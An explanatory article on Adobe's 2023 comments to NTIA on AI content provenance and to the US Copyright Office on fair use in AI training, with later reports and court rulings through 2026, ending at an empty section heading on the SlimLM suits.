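# Adobe's 2023 comments to NTIA and the US Copyright Office on artificial intelligence

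## The two federal inquiries of 2023 and Adobe's stake in them

In 2023 Adobe Inc., the American software company that makes Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere, filed written comments in two federal inquiries into artificial intelligence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was examining how outsiders can come to trust AI systems, and Adobe pressed for labels that show where a piece of content came from. The US Copyright Office was examining AI and copyright, and Adobe defended training AI on copyrighted works as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In the same months, Adobe asked Congress for a new right that would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style.

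Adobe had a commercial stake in the inquiries. In March 2023 it had launched Firefly, a family of generative AI models that make images from typed descriptions, and it marketed Firefly as the safe choice because it had trained the models on licensed pictures. Adobe was therefore telling the government that training without a licence is generally lawful while telling customers that it had not trained Firefly that way. These positions are consistent, since a company may think a practice lawful and still avoid it to prevent lawsuits, but much of the argument about Adobe's comments concerns the tension between them.

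### What the agencies asked

NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy but does not write binding rules for AI companies. On 13 April 2023 it published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (NTIA, 2023) to invite ideas for giving outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. The agency called this "assurance" and modelled it on financial auditing. Audits or certifications might give people a reason to trust claims about AI systems, as an auditor gives investors a reason to believe a company's accounts. The request covered much more than images. Its examples included New York City's law on bias audits for automated hiring tools and the European Union's audits of very large online platforms. Comments were due on 12 June, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 of them. The agency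 planned to use them in a report with policy recommendations, which would inform the Biden administration's wider work on AI.

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. It opened its own inquiry on 30 August 2023 with the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The Office asked for views on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, how much developers should disclose about those works, the legal status of what the models produce, and outputs that imitate an artist's style. It asked because people were applying to register works made partly by machine, and copyright owners such as Getty Images had begun to sue AI developers.

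The Office said the answers would help it judge whether new legislation or regulation was warranted. It could recommend changes to the Copyright Act, but only Congress could make them, and courts would meanwhile decide what the existing Act allows. The Office received more than 10,000 comments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study*, and responded with a three-part report covering digital replicas of real people (July 2024), whether AI outputs can have copyright (January 2025) and training (pre-publication version, May 2025). The lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) point out in *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* that the part on training is not binding.

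The subjects overlapped enough that the Copyright Office itself commented on NTIA's inquiry in a letter dated 12 June 2023 (*USCO Comment to NTIA on AI Accountability*, 2023).

### Adobe's statements in 2023

Adobe's two filings belong to a run of public statements over about six months:

- May: J. Scott Evans, Adobe's senior director for intellectual property and advertising law, spoke at the Copyright Office's listening session on visual art. It was one of four sessions that the Office held that spring, before it published its notice.
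- 12 June: comments to NTIA fell due, Adobe's among them.
- 12 July: Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property. The same day Axios' *Adobe proposes anti-impersonation law* (2023) gave the first report of the proposed right against imitation.
- 12 September: Rao set out the proposal in a blog post under the name Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act. Adobe also signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI that day, as Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, reported for Fortune.
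- 30 October: Adobe filed its comment with the Copyright Office, on the last day of an extended deadline.

Both agencies posted the comments they received on Regulations.gov, and a copy of Adobe's nine-page Copyright Office comment was on DocumentCloud by early November 2023. Readers who do not consult those copies see only the passages that NTIA and the Copyright Office cite in their reports. Rao's testimony to Congress and the written answers he later gave senators are public in full. The testimony covers much of the same ground as the filings, but it is not evidence of what Adobe told either agency.

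### A toolmaker with a model of its own

Most of Adobe's customers in the creative trades pay it for tools. *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (Rao, 2023) lists digital artists, war photographers, fashion designers and advertising staff among these customers. Adobe also runs Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators offer images for licensing. They usually receive 33% of what a buyer pays, according to Creative Bloq. Adobe's Firefly complicates both relationships. A designer who would once have licensed a photograph of an abandoned hospital from Adobe Stock can now type a description and have Firefly generate an image.

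Some customers immediately saw the conflict in the Copyright Office comment. On 5 November 2023, one started a thread on Adobe's forum, *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), asking why the company wanted to help technology firms violate its own customers' rights. Nancy O'Shea, a regular on the forum, replied that the comment made no such argument and that Adobe had trained Firefly on content it owned or had licensed. Her second point was about Adobe's own conduct, but the customer was complaining about what Adobe thought other companies should be free to do.

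Adobe defended companies that had no licensed picture library like its own, even though a rule requiring licences would apparently have handicapped Firefly's rivals. Rao's later replies to the Senate partly explain why. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, he wrote that the narrower dataset had required extra engineering and testing to keep Firefly accurate and reduce bias. He asked the government to support access to data, especially in fields where no large body of licensed material is readily available. Adobe had a large body of licensed images, but it would not necessarily have comparable material for every kind of model it might want to build.

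Rao told the subcommittee that the legality of training was an open question before the courts, and that Adobe had designed Firefly with that uncertainty in mind. The question turns largely on fair use, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976. A judge weighs four factors together, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use. What did the copier do with the work, and was it for profit? A use that gives the material a new purpose or meaning, which lawyers call "transformative", has a better claim than one that merely stands in for the original.
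2. The nature of the copied work. Copying from expressive or unpublished works is harder to excuse, as the law firm Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it in summarising the Office's report. Factual works leave more room.
3. The amount taken, measured against the whole work. A small extract can still count heavily if it is the most important part.
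4. The effect on the market. Does the copying cost the owner sales or licence fees, or would it do so if many people did the same?

### What "licensed" meant for Firefly

Adobe has given slightly different accounts of the first Firefly model's training data. In his July testimony, Rao said that Adobe had trained it only on licensed images from Adobe Stock and would add other sources if needed to improve accuracy or reduce bias. In his later written answers, he repeated that account twice but also twice gave a longer list: Adobe Stock, openly licensed content (which the owner has released for general use) and public-domain images whose copyright has expired. The longer list was already circulating in June 2023, and Adobe (2026) still gives it to contributors when describing the first commercial model. The shorter account looks like the result of imprecise wording.

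Adobe licensed Adobe Stock images through its contributor agreement. VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly* quoted the March 2022 version, under which contributors granted Adobe a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use and modify their work for purposes including "developing new features and services". The quoted clause does not mention AI, and the contributors who spoke to VentureBeat said that nobody had notified them or asked for their consent. Eric Urquhart, an artist who joined in 2012, said that "no one was thinking about AI" then. Dean Samed, who had supplied more than 2,000 images, accepted that Adobe might be within its legal rights but called the practice unfair because Firefly would compete with the people whose images were used to train it.

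The lawyers VentureBeat consulted mostly thought the contributors had a weak case. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex pointed to the breadth of Adobe's terms. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, was more cautious because courts have long disagreed about whether an old contract covers a technology nobody foresaw, as they did over DVDs and streaming. He said the outcome depends on the contract's wording and how much time has passed. Adobe therefore had a plausible legal basis for calling the images licensed, but many contributors had given it broad permission for other reasons, which is much less than consent to train a model that would compete with them.

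Adobe paid contributors later, and at its own discretion. On 13 September 2023, the day Firefly left its test phase, Adobe's Hayward (2023) told contributors in *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training* that their agreement already covered the training but that eligible contributors would receive a bonus. Adobe based the bonus on how many of a contributor's images it had ever approved and how many licences for those images had sold in the year to 2 June 2023, giving more weight to the licences. A photographer whose pictures sold well therefore got more than one whose pictures did not, regardless of how much each had contributed to the model. Adobe has paid a bonus every year since. The fourth, also discretionary, went out on 17 September 2026, and Adobe still offered Stock contributors no way to opt out of training.

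In June 2023 Adobe announced that it would indemnify enterprise customers. If someone sued one of them for copyright infringement over a Firefly image, Adobe would take over the defence and cover some of the cost. This is better evidence of Adobe's confidence in its dataset than its marketing is, since Adobe stood to lose money if it was wrong. By 2026 Adobe was offering the indemnity only to customers on "qualifying plans", with further terms.

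### Midjourney's images in the training set

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that some of Firefly's training images had come from other companies' AI, including Midjourney, an image generator whose developer had trained it on pictures scraped from the web. The Star also ran the report, as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). The images came through Adobe Stock, which had formally accepted AI-generated submissions since late 2022. Contributors had to mark these submissions as AI-generated but did not have to name the tool, and Adobe then trained Firefly on part of the Stock library. Adobe said AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training images. Its executives had spoken of hundreds of millions of images in all, so 5% would be ten million or more.

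In June 2023, an employee on Adobe's Stock team had told contributors on Discord that Firefly's commercial version would have a new training database without AI-generated content. But by September, Hayward was writing that such images improved the dataset and that Adobe had decided to keep them. Bloomberg's sources inside the company described disagreement since Firefly's early days over the ethics of using them.

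Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to Stock, AI-generated or not, to keep out other people's intellectual property, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. But Creative Bloq reproduced a post claiming that many AI images in Adobe Stock still carried artists' names in their metadata, left over from the original prompts, and that some of those artists were suing Stability AI, another AI developer.

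Bloomberg wrote that Adobe had never made clear in public that it used competitors' images. That seems fair, though Rao's blog post of 12 September 2023, which Meyer quoted at the time, had listed "moderated generative AI content" among Firefly's sources without saying whose AI had generated it. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that using competitors' images probably made Firefly no less safe for commercial users, but that it undermined the claim that Firefly was different from its rivals.

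The word "licensed" is also somewhat imprecise here. A contributor who submits a Midjourney picture can give Adobe permission to use the file, but not on behalf of the artists whose work Midjourney's developer had copied. The contributor may not even own a copyright to license. Rao told the Senate that unmodified AI output may not be copyrightable, and in February 2023 the Copyright Office had refused protection to the Midjourney images in a graphic novel.

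### How Adobe describes the data in 2026

Adobe now says on its website that it trains Firefly on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on public-domain content. It says it does not mine the web and has never trained Firefly on its users' own work. The summaries required by the European Union's AI Act give more detail. For Firefly Image Model 5, Adobe (2025) reported more than a billion images, including a public dataset called OpenImages, freely usable pictures from Flickr, and synthetic images made with Adobe's own models. For Firefly Video Model 2, Adobe (2026) also reported footage newly filmed under licence and material that vendors had altered with their own models. *Adobe Firefly*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades such summaries, gave one of Adobe's a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness.

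Neither summary gives a figure for Stock images that contributors made with rival AI tools. Such images are still present, as the 2026 bonus covered generative AI content that Adobe had considered for training in the year to June 2026.

The description also applies to less than the name might suggest. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* noted that the Firefly app now offers models from partners such as Google and Runway, which have not made Adobe's commitments about training data. Adobe also builds models outside the Firefly family. Authors have sued it over SlimLM, a set of small language models that they say Adobe trained on pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) reported two such suits by February 2026, and a further complaint, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026), followed in May. The plaintiffs in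 that case draw a contrast with Firefly, arguing that Adobe pays the people whose images it trains on but has paid book authors nothing.

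## The comment to NTIA on disclosure and provenance, June 2023

NTIA answered its commenters in March 2024 with Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024). Its footnotes cite Adobe's comment for these recommendations:

- People should know when an AI system that affects them is in use (pages 4 to 6 of the comment).
- Companies should have to account for their AI systems in proportion to the risk (page 7).
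- The federal government should make more datasets available to developers (page 8).

The footnotes list Adobe alongside other commenters without quoting it, so they show Adobe's views but not its arguments for them. Rao gave fuller reasons in his undated written answers to the Senate, which he wrote after the July hearing.

### Review by use

Rao wanted regulators to sort AI systems into high and low risk and focus on the high-risk ones, such as those that make decisions about health, employment, housing or finance. He wrote that they should look at each use separately rather than apply one standard to everything labelled general-purpose AI. If one model both drafted greeting cards and ranked job applicants, they would review only the ranking. Adobe still held this view two years later, telling the White House in *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth* (2025)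 that AI "isn't a one-size-fits-all technology".

NTIA agreed that obligations should rise with risk, and Goodman conceded that it is hard to call a system high-risk without knowing its use. But she also described a rival approach, in which the most capable models get extra scrutiny regardless of their intended use. The case for it is that people deploy models in ways their developers never intended, and a review organised by use can miss a use nobody has thought of. Rao's approach also suits Adobe, because his examples of high risk do not include image generators like Firefly. People can use these to deceive voters or ruin a reputation, and Adobe mainly proposed labels to address those harms.

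To show why developers need more data, Rao gave the example of a system that draws lawyers as men because it was trained only on images of male lawyers. NTIA was sympathetic but put more weight on data for testing. It recommended federal support for datasets that evaluators could use to check whether systems are fair and effective, and for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing power for researchers.

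### How Content Credentials work

Adobe favors provenance as the way to tell people about AI in images, audio and video. Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was made or changed. Adobe's product for this, Content Credentials, uses an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Adobe also leads the Content Authenticity Initiative, a broader group that promotes the technology and had more than 1,500 members in 2023.

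Brooke (2024), in *Provenance*, a set of Adobe slides for state legislators, compares a credential to a nutrition label. The software makes and checks one roughly as follows:

1. It records facts about the file: the tool or camera, the date and the edits. The creator can add a name or a location.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a different string. The hash goes into the record.
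3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate identifying the signer, which is often the toolmaker and not the artist.
4. Later, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks that the signature is valid and that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

NTIA's *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), the web version of the report's chapter on provenance, explains that if somebody alters the image or the record without the signing key, the two no longer match. NTIA says the signatures are designed to be "tamper-proof". In a statement to senators, Andy Parsons, who ran the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, used the phrase "tamper evident", which is more accurate because anyone can still change the file, but a checker will notice.

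Suppose a designer asks Firefly for a picture of an abandoned hospital. Firefly automatically attaches a credential marking it as AI-generated. (Users had made nearly 6 billion assets with Firefly by March 2024, according to Adobe's case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition.) The designer then opens the picture in Photoshop, with Content Credentials switched on, and replaces the sky. Photoshop adds the edit to a new record, keeps Firefly's record inside it as history, and signs the result.

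She posts the picture on two platforms. The first keeps the credential and displays an icon. A reader who clicks it learns that Firefly generated the picture and that someone edited it in Photoshop. The second compresses the picture and discards the attached data. The picture looks the same there, but a reader can no longer learn its history from the file. Taking a screenshot would also remove the data.

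Platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, which changes the hash, so the original credential fails the check unless the platform adds a signed record of its own changes. The first platform therefore has to do engineering work to keep the provenance data.

### Watermarks

A watermark puts the information in the picture itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, changes pixels too subtly for people to see, and its detector can still find the pattern after someone has applied a filter or compressed the file. A watermark therefore stays in copies that would lose a credential, but it usually carries much less information. It may identify the AI system that made a picture, but it will not list later edits. Detectors may also return only a probability, especially for text.

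Another weakness of watermarks is that checking for one generally requires knowing something about the pattern that people trying to remove it do not know. NTIA doubted that anyone could keep this knowledge secret if open-source software had to embed and read the marks. C2PA signatures avoid this problem because anyone can verify them without knowing the signing key.

Adobe now combines metadata with watermarking and fingerprinting. It describes Content Credentials as "durable" metadata, according to TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection*. In the durable version, if a platform strips the metadata from a picture file, software can use an invisible watermark and a fingerprint of the picture to find a stored copy. This handles accidental loss well, but it only helps readers whose software looks for the stored copy.

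### What a credential can and cannot establish

Content Credentials are voluntary, so someone making a fake to deceive people can choose a tool that attaches none, and has no reason to sign the fake honestly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists whom NTIA cites, criticised the approach because it covers only people who opt in and leaves most content unauthenticated. Adobe's reply, as Brooke told the legislators, is that the "vast majority" of digital content does not necessarily require transparency, while some kinds need more context before people can trust them. That is reasonable for a newspaper that wants to prove a photograph is its own, but it does little for someone who has received an unsigned video of a politician and wants to know whether it is fake.

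A valid signature does not make the content true either. A photographer can stage a scene or write a false caption under a genuine picture, and the credential will still pass every check. Parsons accepted that viewers must make that judgement. He gave the example of a photograph of a candidate shaking hands with voters, which an editor had altered using AI. The candidate was there, so the picture was still authentic for its purpose, and the label let people see the changes and decide for themselves. The example is also an argument against simpler labels, because a notice saying only "made with AI" would have made readers suspicious of a fair picture.

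NTIA warned that the absence of a credential does not necessarily support any conclusion about where content came from, since a platform may have stripped it or the creator may never have had one. But it also predicted that once credentials were common, people might suspect that anything without one was AI-made. Honest people who do not attach credentials to their work would then come under suspicion.

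### The duty to preserve provenance data

Rao asked Congress to require any product or platform that receives content with provenance data to preserve and display that data, so that consumers could better decide what to trust and artists would keep the credit for their work. He had made a similar point at the hearing, when Senator Chris Coons asked whether Congress should require an option for artists to keep their work out of AI training. Rao saw an opportunity to require that such a tag or credential be carried "wherever the content goes", as Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI* reported.

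C2PA had identified the same obstacle in its own comment to NTIA, writing that the scheme would struggle until the companies that make creative tools worked with those that display content (social media, browsers and device makers). Adobe could put credentials on every Firefly image and still achieve little if Instagram removed them. Adobe also had a commercial interest in the duty, since it had already built signing into its own products and the law would require other companies to carry the resulting credentials.

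The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, agreed with Adobe that people should know when they are dealing with AI. But its *Comments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023) opposed requiring anyone to use a provenance standard. It argued that such a mandate would suppress lawful images by people who lacked the resources to use the tools, had not heard of them, or did not want to use them. Some people, such as someone filming police abuse, would be in danger if others could trace a picture back to them.

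This objection does not directly apply to Adobe's request that platforms keep data a creator had already chosen to attach. Parsons in effect made the same distinction, saying that credentials are opt-in and that people who fear reprisals can leave them off or limit what they show. Adobe later released an app for signing files in batches, and PYMNTS's *Adobe Debuts App to Protect Against AI Content Copycats* reported that creators control whether it includes their name, website and social media accounts.

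The reply is sound, but it leaves two problems. A duty to display could publish a name or location that somebody had attached without thinking. Parsons also said that the amount of transparency would affect trust, which concedes that an anonymous witness may be believed less. A preservation duty would increase that disadvantage by making credentials more common.

### What NTIA concluded

NTIA accepted much of the case for provenance. It called developing methods to trace AI outputs a high priority and noted that government had helped spread shared technical standards before, including those for chip bank cards and electronic medical records. It agreed with C2PA that credentials would need wide adoption by both content producers and the applications that distribute their content.

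Goodman proposed that federal agencies conduct and support more research on provenance technologies. None of the NTIA report's eight recommendations would require platforms to preserve provenance data, and the mandatory measures it favoured mainly concerned independent evaluation of high-risk systems and conditions on government contractors. NTIA had therefore endorsed Adobe's diagnosis but not the legal remedy that Rao sought from Congress.

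The report also relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on authenticating content and was meant to have federal agencies mark their own content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Adoption and law by late 2026

Camera makers adopted Content Credentials fairly quickly. Leica released the first camera with them built in during October 2023, and in 2025 Google began attaching them to photographs taken with the Pixel 10's camera app. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got a Z6III camera to put a cryptographically valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

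Platforms have been less reliable. TikTok started reading Content Credentials in 2024 to label AI-generated videos from elsewhere, and LinkedIn began displaying the credentials. But when The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The test used only one video, but it was an easy test because Sora had attached a credential for the platforms to read.

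California has come closest to enacting what Adobe asked for. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires the makers of widely used image, video and audio generators to embed hidden provenance information in their output. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed that requirement until 2 August 2026 and added requirements for large online platforms. From 1 January 2027, they must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must give users the option to embed it.

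The duty on platforms covers information about the system or device, not information that could identify a particular user. This eases concern about exposing people, but it gives artists less than Rao wanted, because he had asked Congress to make platforms preserve attribution too.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI, including Adobe, to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form so that others can detect them as artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market. Article 50 does not require platforms to keep the mark when someone uploads a file, which is when the designer's hospital picture lost its history.

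## The comment to the Copyright Office on training and fair use, October 2023

Developers have to copy a picture to train a model on it. They download the file, convert it, store it and load it into memory. Few commenters to the Copyright Office disputed that this copying needs either a licence or a legal defence. Adobe argued in its comment of 30 October 2023 that fair use provides the defence. The core of its argument is on pages 3 and 4 of the comment, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes in two footnotes.

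Adobe reasoned that training uses the pictures only temporarily, and only for the "unprotected ideas, concepts, and styles" in them. Its examples were the number of fingers on a human hand and what cars look like. A photographer's copyright covers the lighting and framing of her picture of a hand, but anyone may learn from the picture that hands have five fingers. Adobe concluded that training is transformative, and compared it to the copying in two video game cases.

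### Sega and Connectix

In the early 1990s the game maker Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence from Sega. Sega did not publish the technical requirements a game had to meet to run on the console, so Accolade copied Sega's game programs in full and translated the machine code into a form its engineers could read. The engineers worked out the requirements, recorded them in a manual, and used it to make Accolade's own games run on the Genesis.

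In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Accolade's copying was fair use. Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the parts of the program that copyright does not protect, and it could reach them only by copying the whole program.

Connectix sold an emulator that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The company's engineers repeatedly copied the console's built-in software to see how it behaved, then wrote their own version. The emulator contained none of Sony's code. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit again found fair use and called the emulator "modestly transformative". Sony might lose some console sales, but the court regarded that as legitimate competition.

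Lawyers call this intermediate copying, because the copy is a step towards a product that does not contain the copied expression. In both cases, the defendant had copied entire programs, but the court gave this very little weight.

### How far the comparison holds

Suppose a developer trains an image model on a million photographs that include hands. The developer copies each photograph whole, as Accolade copied each program. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The weights correspond to Accolade's manual, and a new picture of a hand generated by the model corresponds to Accolade's new game.

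However, the manual contained only technical requirements, while a model's weights can retain some of the pictures it was trained on. Researchers prompted one image model with the name Ann Graham Lotz and got back a nearly identical copy of a portrait in its training data. Such cases seem to be exceptions. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, pointed out to the Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up 4 gigabytes, while the images in its training dataset take up about 80,000. The model therefore cannot contain all of them.

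Necessity is a harder problem for Adobe. Accolade's engineers could not read Sega's machine code without copying and translating it, but anyone can count the fingers in a photograph by looking. The developer needs a copy only because a machine does the learning. It also does not need any particular photograph. The Association of American Publishers made the same point about text, arguing that developers generally have substitutes for any one work. The Ninth Circuit itself limited the two cases this way in 2017, when it rejected a comparison to them by VidAngel, a film-filtering service, because VidAngel was not copying the films to reach functional elements it could not otherwise access.

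Meta answered that a model can learn the facts it needs only from an enormous amount of material, which nobody could license piece by piece. That is a reasonable argument for copying a great many works, but unlike the rule in Sega, it depends on how hard licensing really is.

The Copyright Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright (Reply Comments)* (2023), a submission from the rightsholders' side, also disputed the claims that models learn only unprotected things and that existing cases create a blanket exception for AI training. The U.S. Copyright Office later questioned whether developers want only facts, reasoning that a developer who only wanted a model to know what the physical world looks like could train it on footage from street-view cars and security cameras.

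Developers often choose stock photography instead, which suggests that they also want the expressive qualities of the pictures. Adobe trained Firefly mainly on stock photography. Adobe could reply that it had listed "styles" among the things a model learns, and that copyright does not protect style as such. But that defence differs from saying that the model learns how many fingers people have, and Adobe thought imitation of style harmful enough to ask Congress for a separate right against it.

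The two cases support Adobe more strongly on competition. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and Meta quoted that decision to argue that entering the same market does not by itself rule out fair use. Rightsholders replied that image generators compete on a different scale because they can produce pictures faster than any illustrator.

Even if training is transformative, it may not be fair use. The Copyright Alliance's *Reply Comments* (2023) relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a May 2023 Supreme Court decision about a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait based on a photograph. The group read the decision as confirming that a transformative purpose does not by itself determine whether a use is fair. Older cases in which such a purpose usually won are therefore a less reliable guide now.

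Artists mostly objected to the lack of consent. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator, told the Office that developers had taken almost all her work without asking, crediting or paying her. The Adobe customer who complained in response to *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* feared that Adobe's promise not to train on customers' files would mean little if the company could wait until they posted their work elsewhere and train on it then. Adobe's policy is not to mine the web to train Firefly, but the legal argument in its comment would permit it.

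### Why Adobe defended unlicensed training

Adobe's stated reasons concern the quality of models. In written answers to the Senate, separate from the comment, Rao stressed access to data, accuracy and less bias. Meta told the Copyright Office that a model trained only on public-domain books, for example, might not understand modern customs and could absorb the prejudices of the late nineteenth century.

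Adobe's commercial interests have to be inferred, and they include reasons both to favor and to oppose a licensing rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such a rule would limit competition to companies that have "their own trove of images" or can make a deal with one that does. Adobe has such a trove. But a ruling against unlicensed training could have made its future text models riskier, along with Firefly's existing dataset, which included images from rival generators. Adobe may well have held its stated view sincerely and also benefited from it.

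### The Do Not Train tag and disclosure

When Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023, it announced a Do Not Train tag that creators who objected to AI training on their work could attach to a file through Content Credentials. A developer's software would read the tag and leave the file out of the training data. Rao promoted the idea to the Senate that July.

The tag is a request, and in the United States no general rule requires developers to honour it. If training is fair use, an artist's refusal does not by itself make it unlawful. A refusal has more force in the EU, where the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they can lawfully access them, unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice.

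The Association of Medical Illustrators told the Copyright Office that opting out was a "red herring". People can easily remove metadata, artists do not control the code of every website that shows their work, and pirate sites supply more copies. A tag on the artist's own file does not help if the developer finds an untagged copy. Adobe's proposed duty on platforms to preserve credentials would reduce this problem, but it would not affect copies already in circulation.

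Artists also need to know what developers trained on. Adobe has favoured describing types of training data over listing every work, and the summaries it publishes under the EU's AI Act take roughly that form. Describing types is much easier for a developer with a billion images, but a photographer cannot use such a description to check whether her work is among them.

### The Copyright Office's answer

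In its May 2025 report, the Office accepted part of Adobe's argument. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would "often be transformative", but that how transformative it is depends on the model's purpose. A model trained to moderate online content has a very different purpose from the books and articles it learns from, while one trained on an animated series to generate pictures of the same characters has a similar purpose to the series. If the model makes new works for the same audience as the originals, the use is "at best, modestly transformative".

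The Office saw real differences between intermediate copying of computer code and of expressive works, but it did not dismiss the comparison. Copying whole works may count less heavily against a developer that effectively prevents its model from reproducing them, so filters on prompts and outputs matter legally. Adobe's argument was mainly about training, while the Office also considered what users could get out of the finished model.

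The Office went furthest on market harm, arguing that AI outputs can damage authors even without copying any particular work, by flooding the market with similar ones. Its example was thousands of AI-generated romance novels taking sales from the human-written novels used in training. It also counted competition from imitations of an artist's style. The Office admitted that this theory of "market dilution" was "uncharted territory", and critics such as Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, knew of no fair use case that went that far. If courts adopt the theory, Adobe cannot rebut a claim of market harm simply by showing that a model learned unprotected styles.

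The Office also thought unlicensed training harder to defend where developers can reasonably buy licences, and easier where they cannot find or bargain with the owners. It listed large stock photography collections among the material that is easier to license. Commenters had cited Adobe's Firefly to show that developers could build useful AI without unlicensed works, and the Office listed it among image models trained on licensed data. Adobe's own product had thus become evidence that developers may not need the unlicensed training its comment defended. That evidence is limited because a stock library can supply photographs but not the variety of text that a general language model uses.

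The Office did not favour making artists opt out. It considered this inconsistent with the principle that copyright owners must consent to uses covered by their rights, although that principle does not apply where a use is fair. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

The Office released the pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. The Office said it expected no substantive changes in the final version, but no final version had appeared by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

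### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models is highly transformative, as Adobe had argued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep in a central library, and Alsup held that later using them for training did not excuse this. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

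In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had not produced evidence of the right kind of market harm, but he thought market dilution could defeat fair use in many other cases. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, a position more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's. Neither case decided whether training an image generator is fair use.

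*Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025) dealt with intermediate copying more directly. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Ross argued that it had only turned the headnotes into numerical data and never showed them to users. Judge Bibas rejected the fair use defence, revising his own 2023 decision. He distinguished Sega and Connectix as cases about code, where the copying was necessary to reach unprotected ideas. He gave Ross credit for keeping the headnotes from the public, but found that it had used them to build a competitor to Westlaw.

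Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little explanation of why this copying differed from the copying that courts had allowed for plagiarism detection and book search. The closest he found was that Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reported that, on appeal, Judge Emil Bove questioned whether the copying was necessary, since Ross already had the judicial opinions that the headnotes summarised but chose not to use them.

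The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. It called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for protecting the headnotes at all, arguing that it had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued that the reasoning also threatens developers of generative AI.

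The decision weakens any claim that intermediate copying is fair whenever users don't see the copies. But Ross's tool found existing judicial opinions rather than generating new text, and the court distinguished it from generative AI. The ruling also does not bind courts in California, where Sega and Connectix remain binding precedents.

### The SlimLM suits

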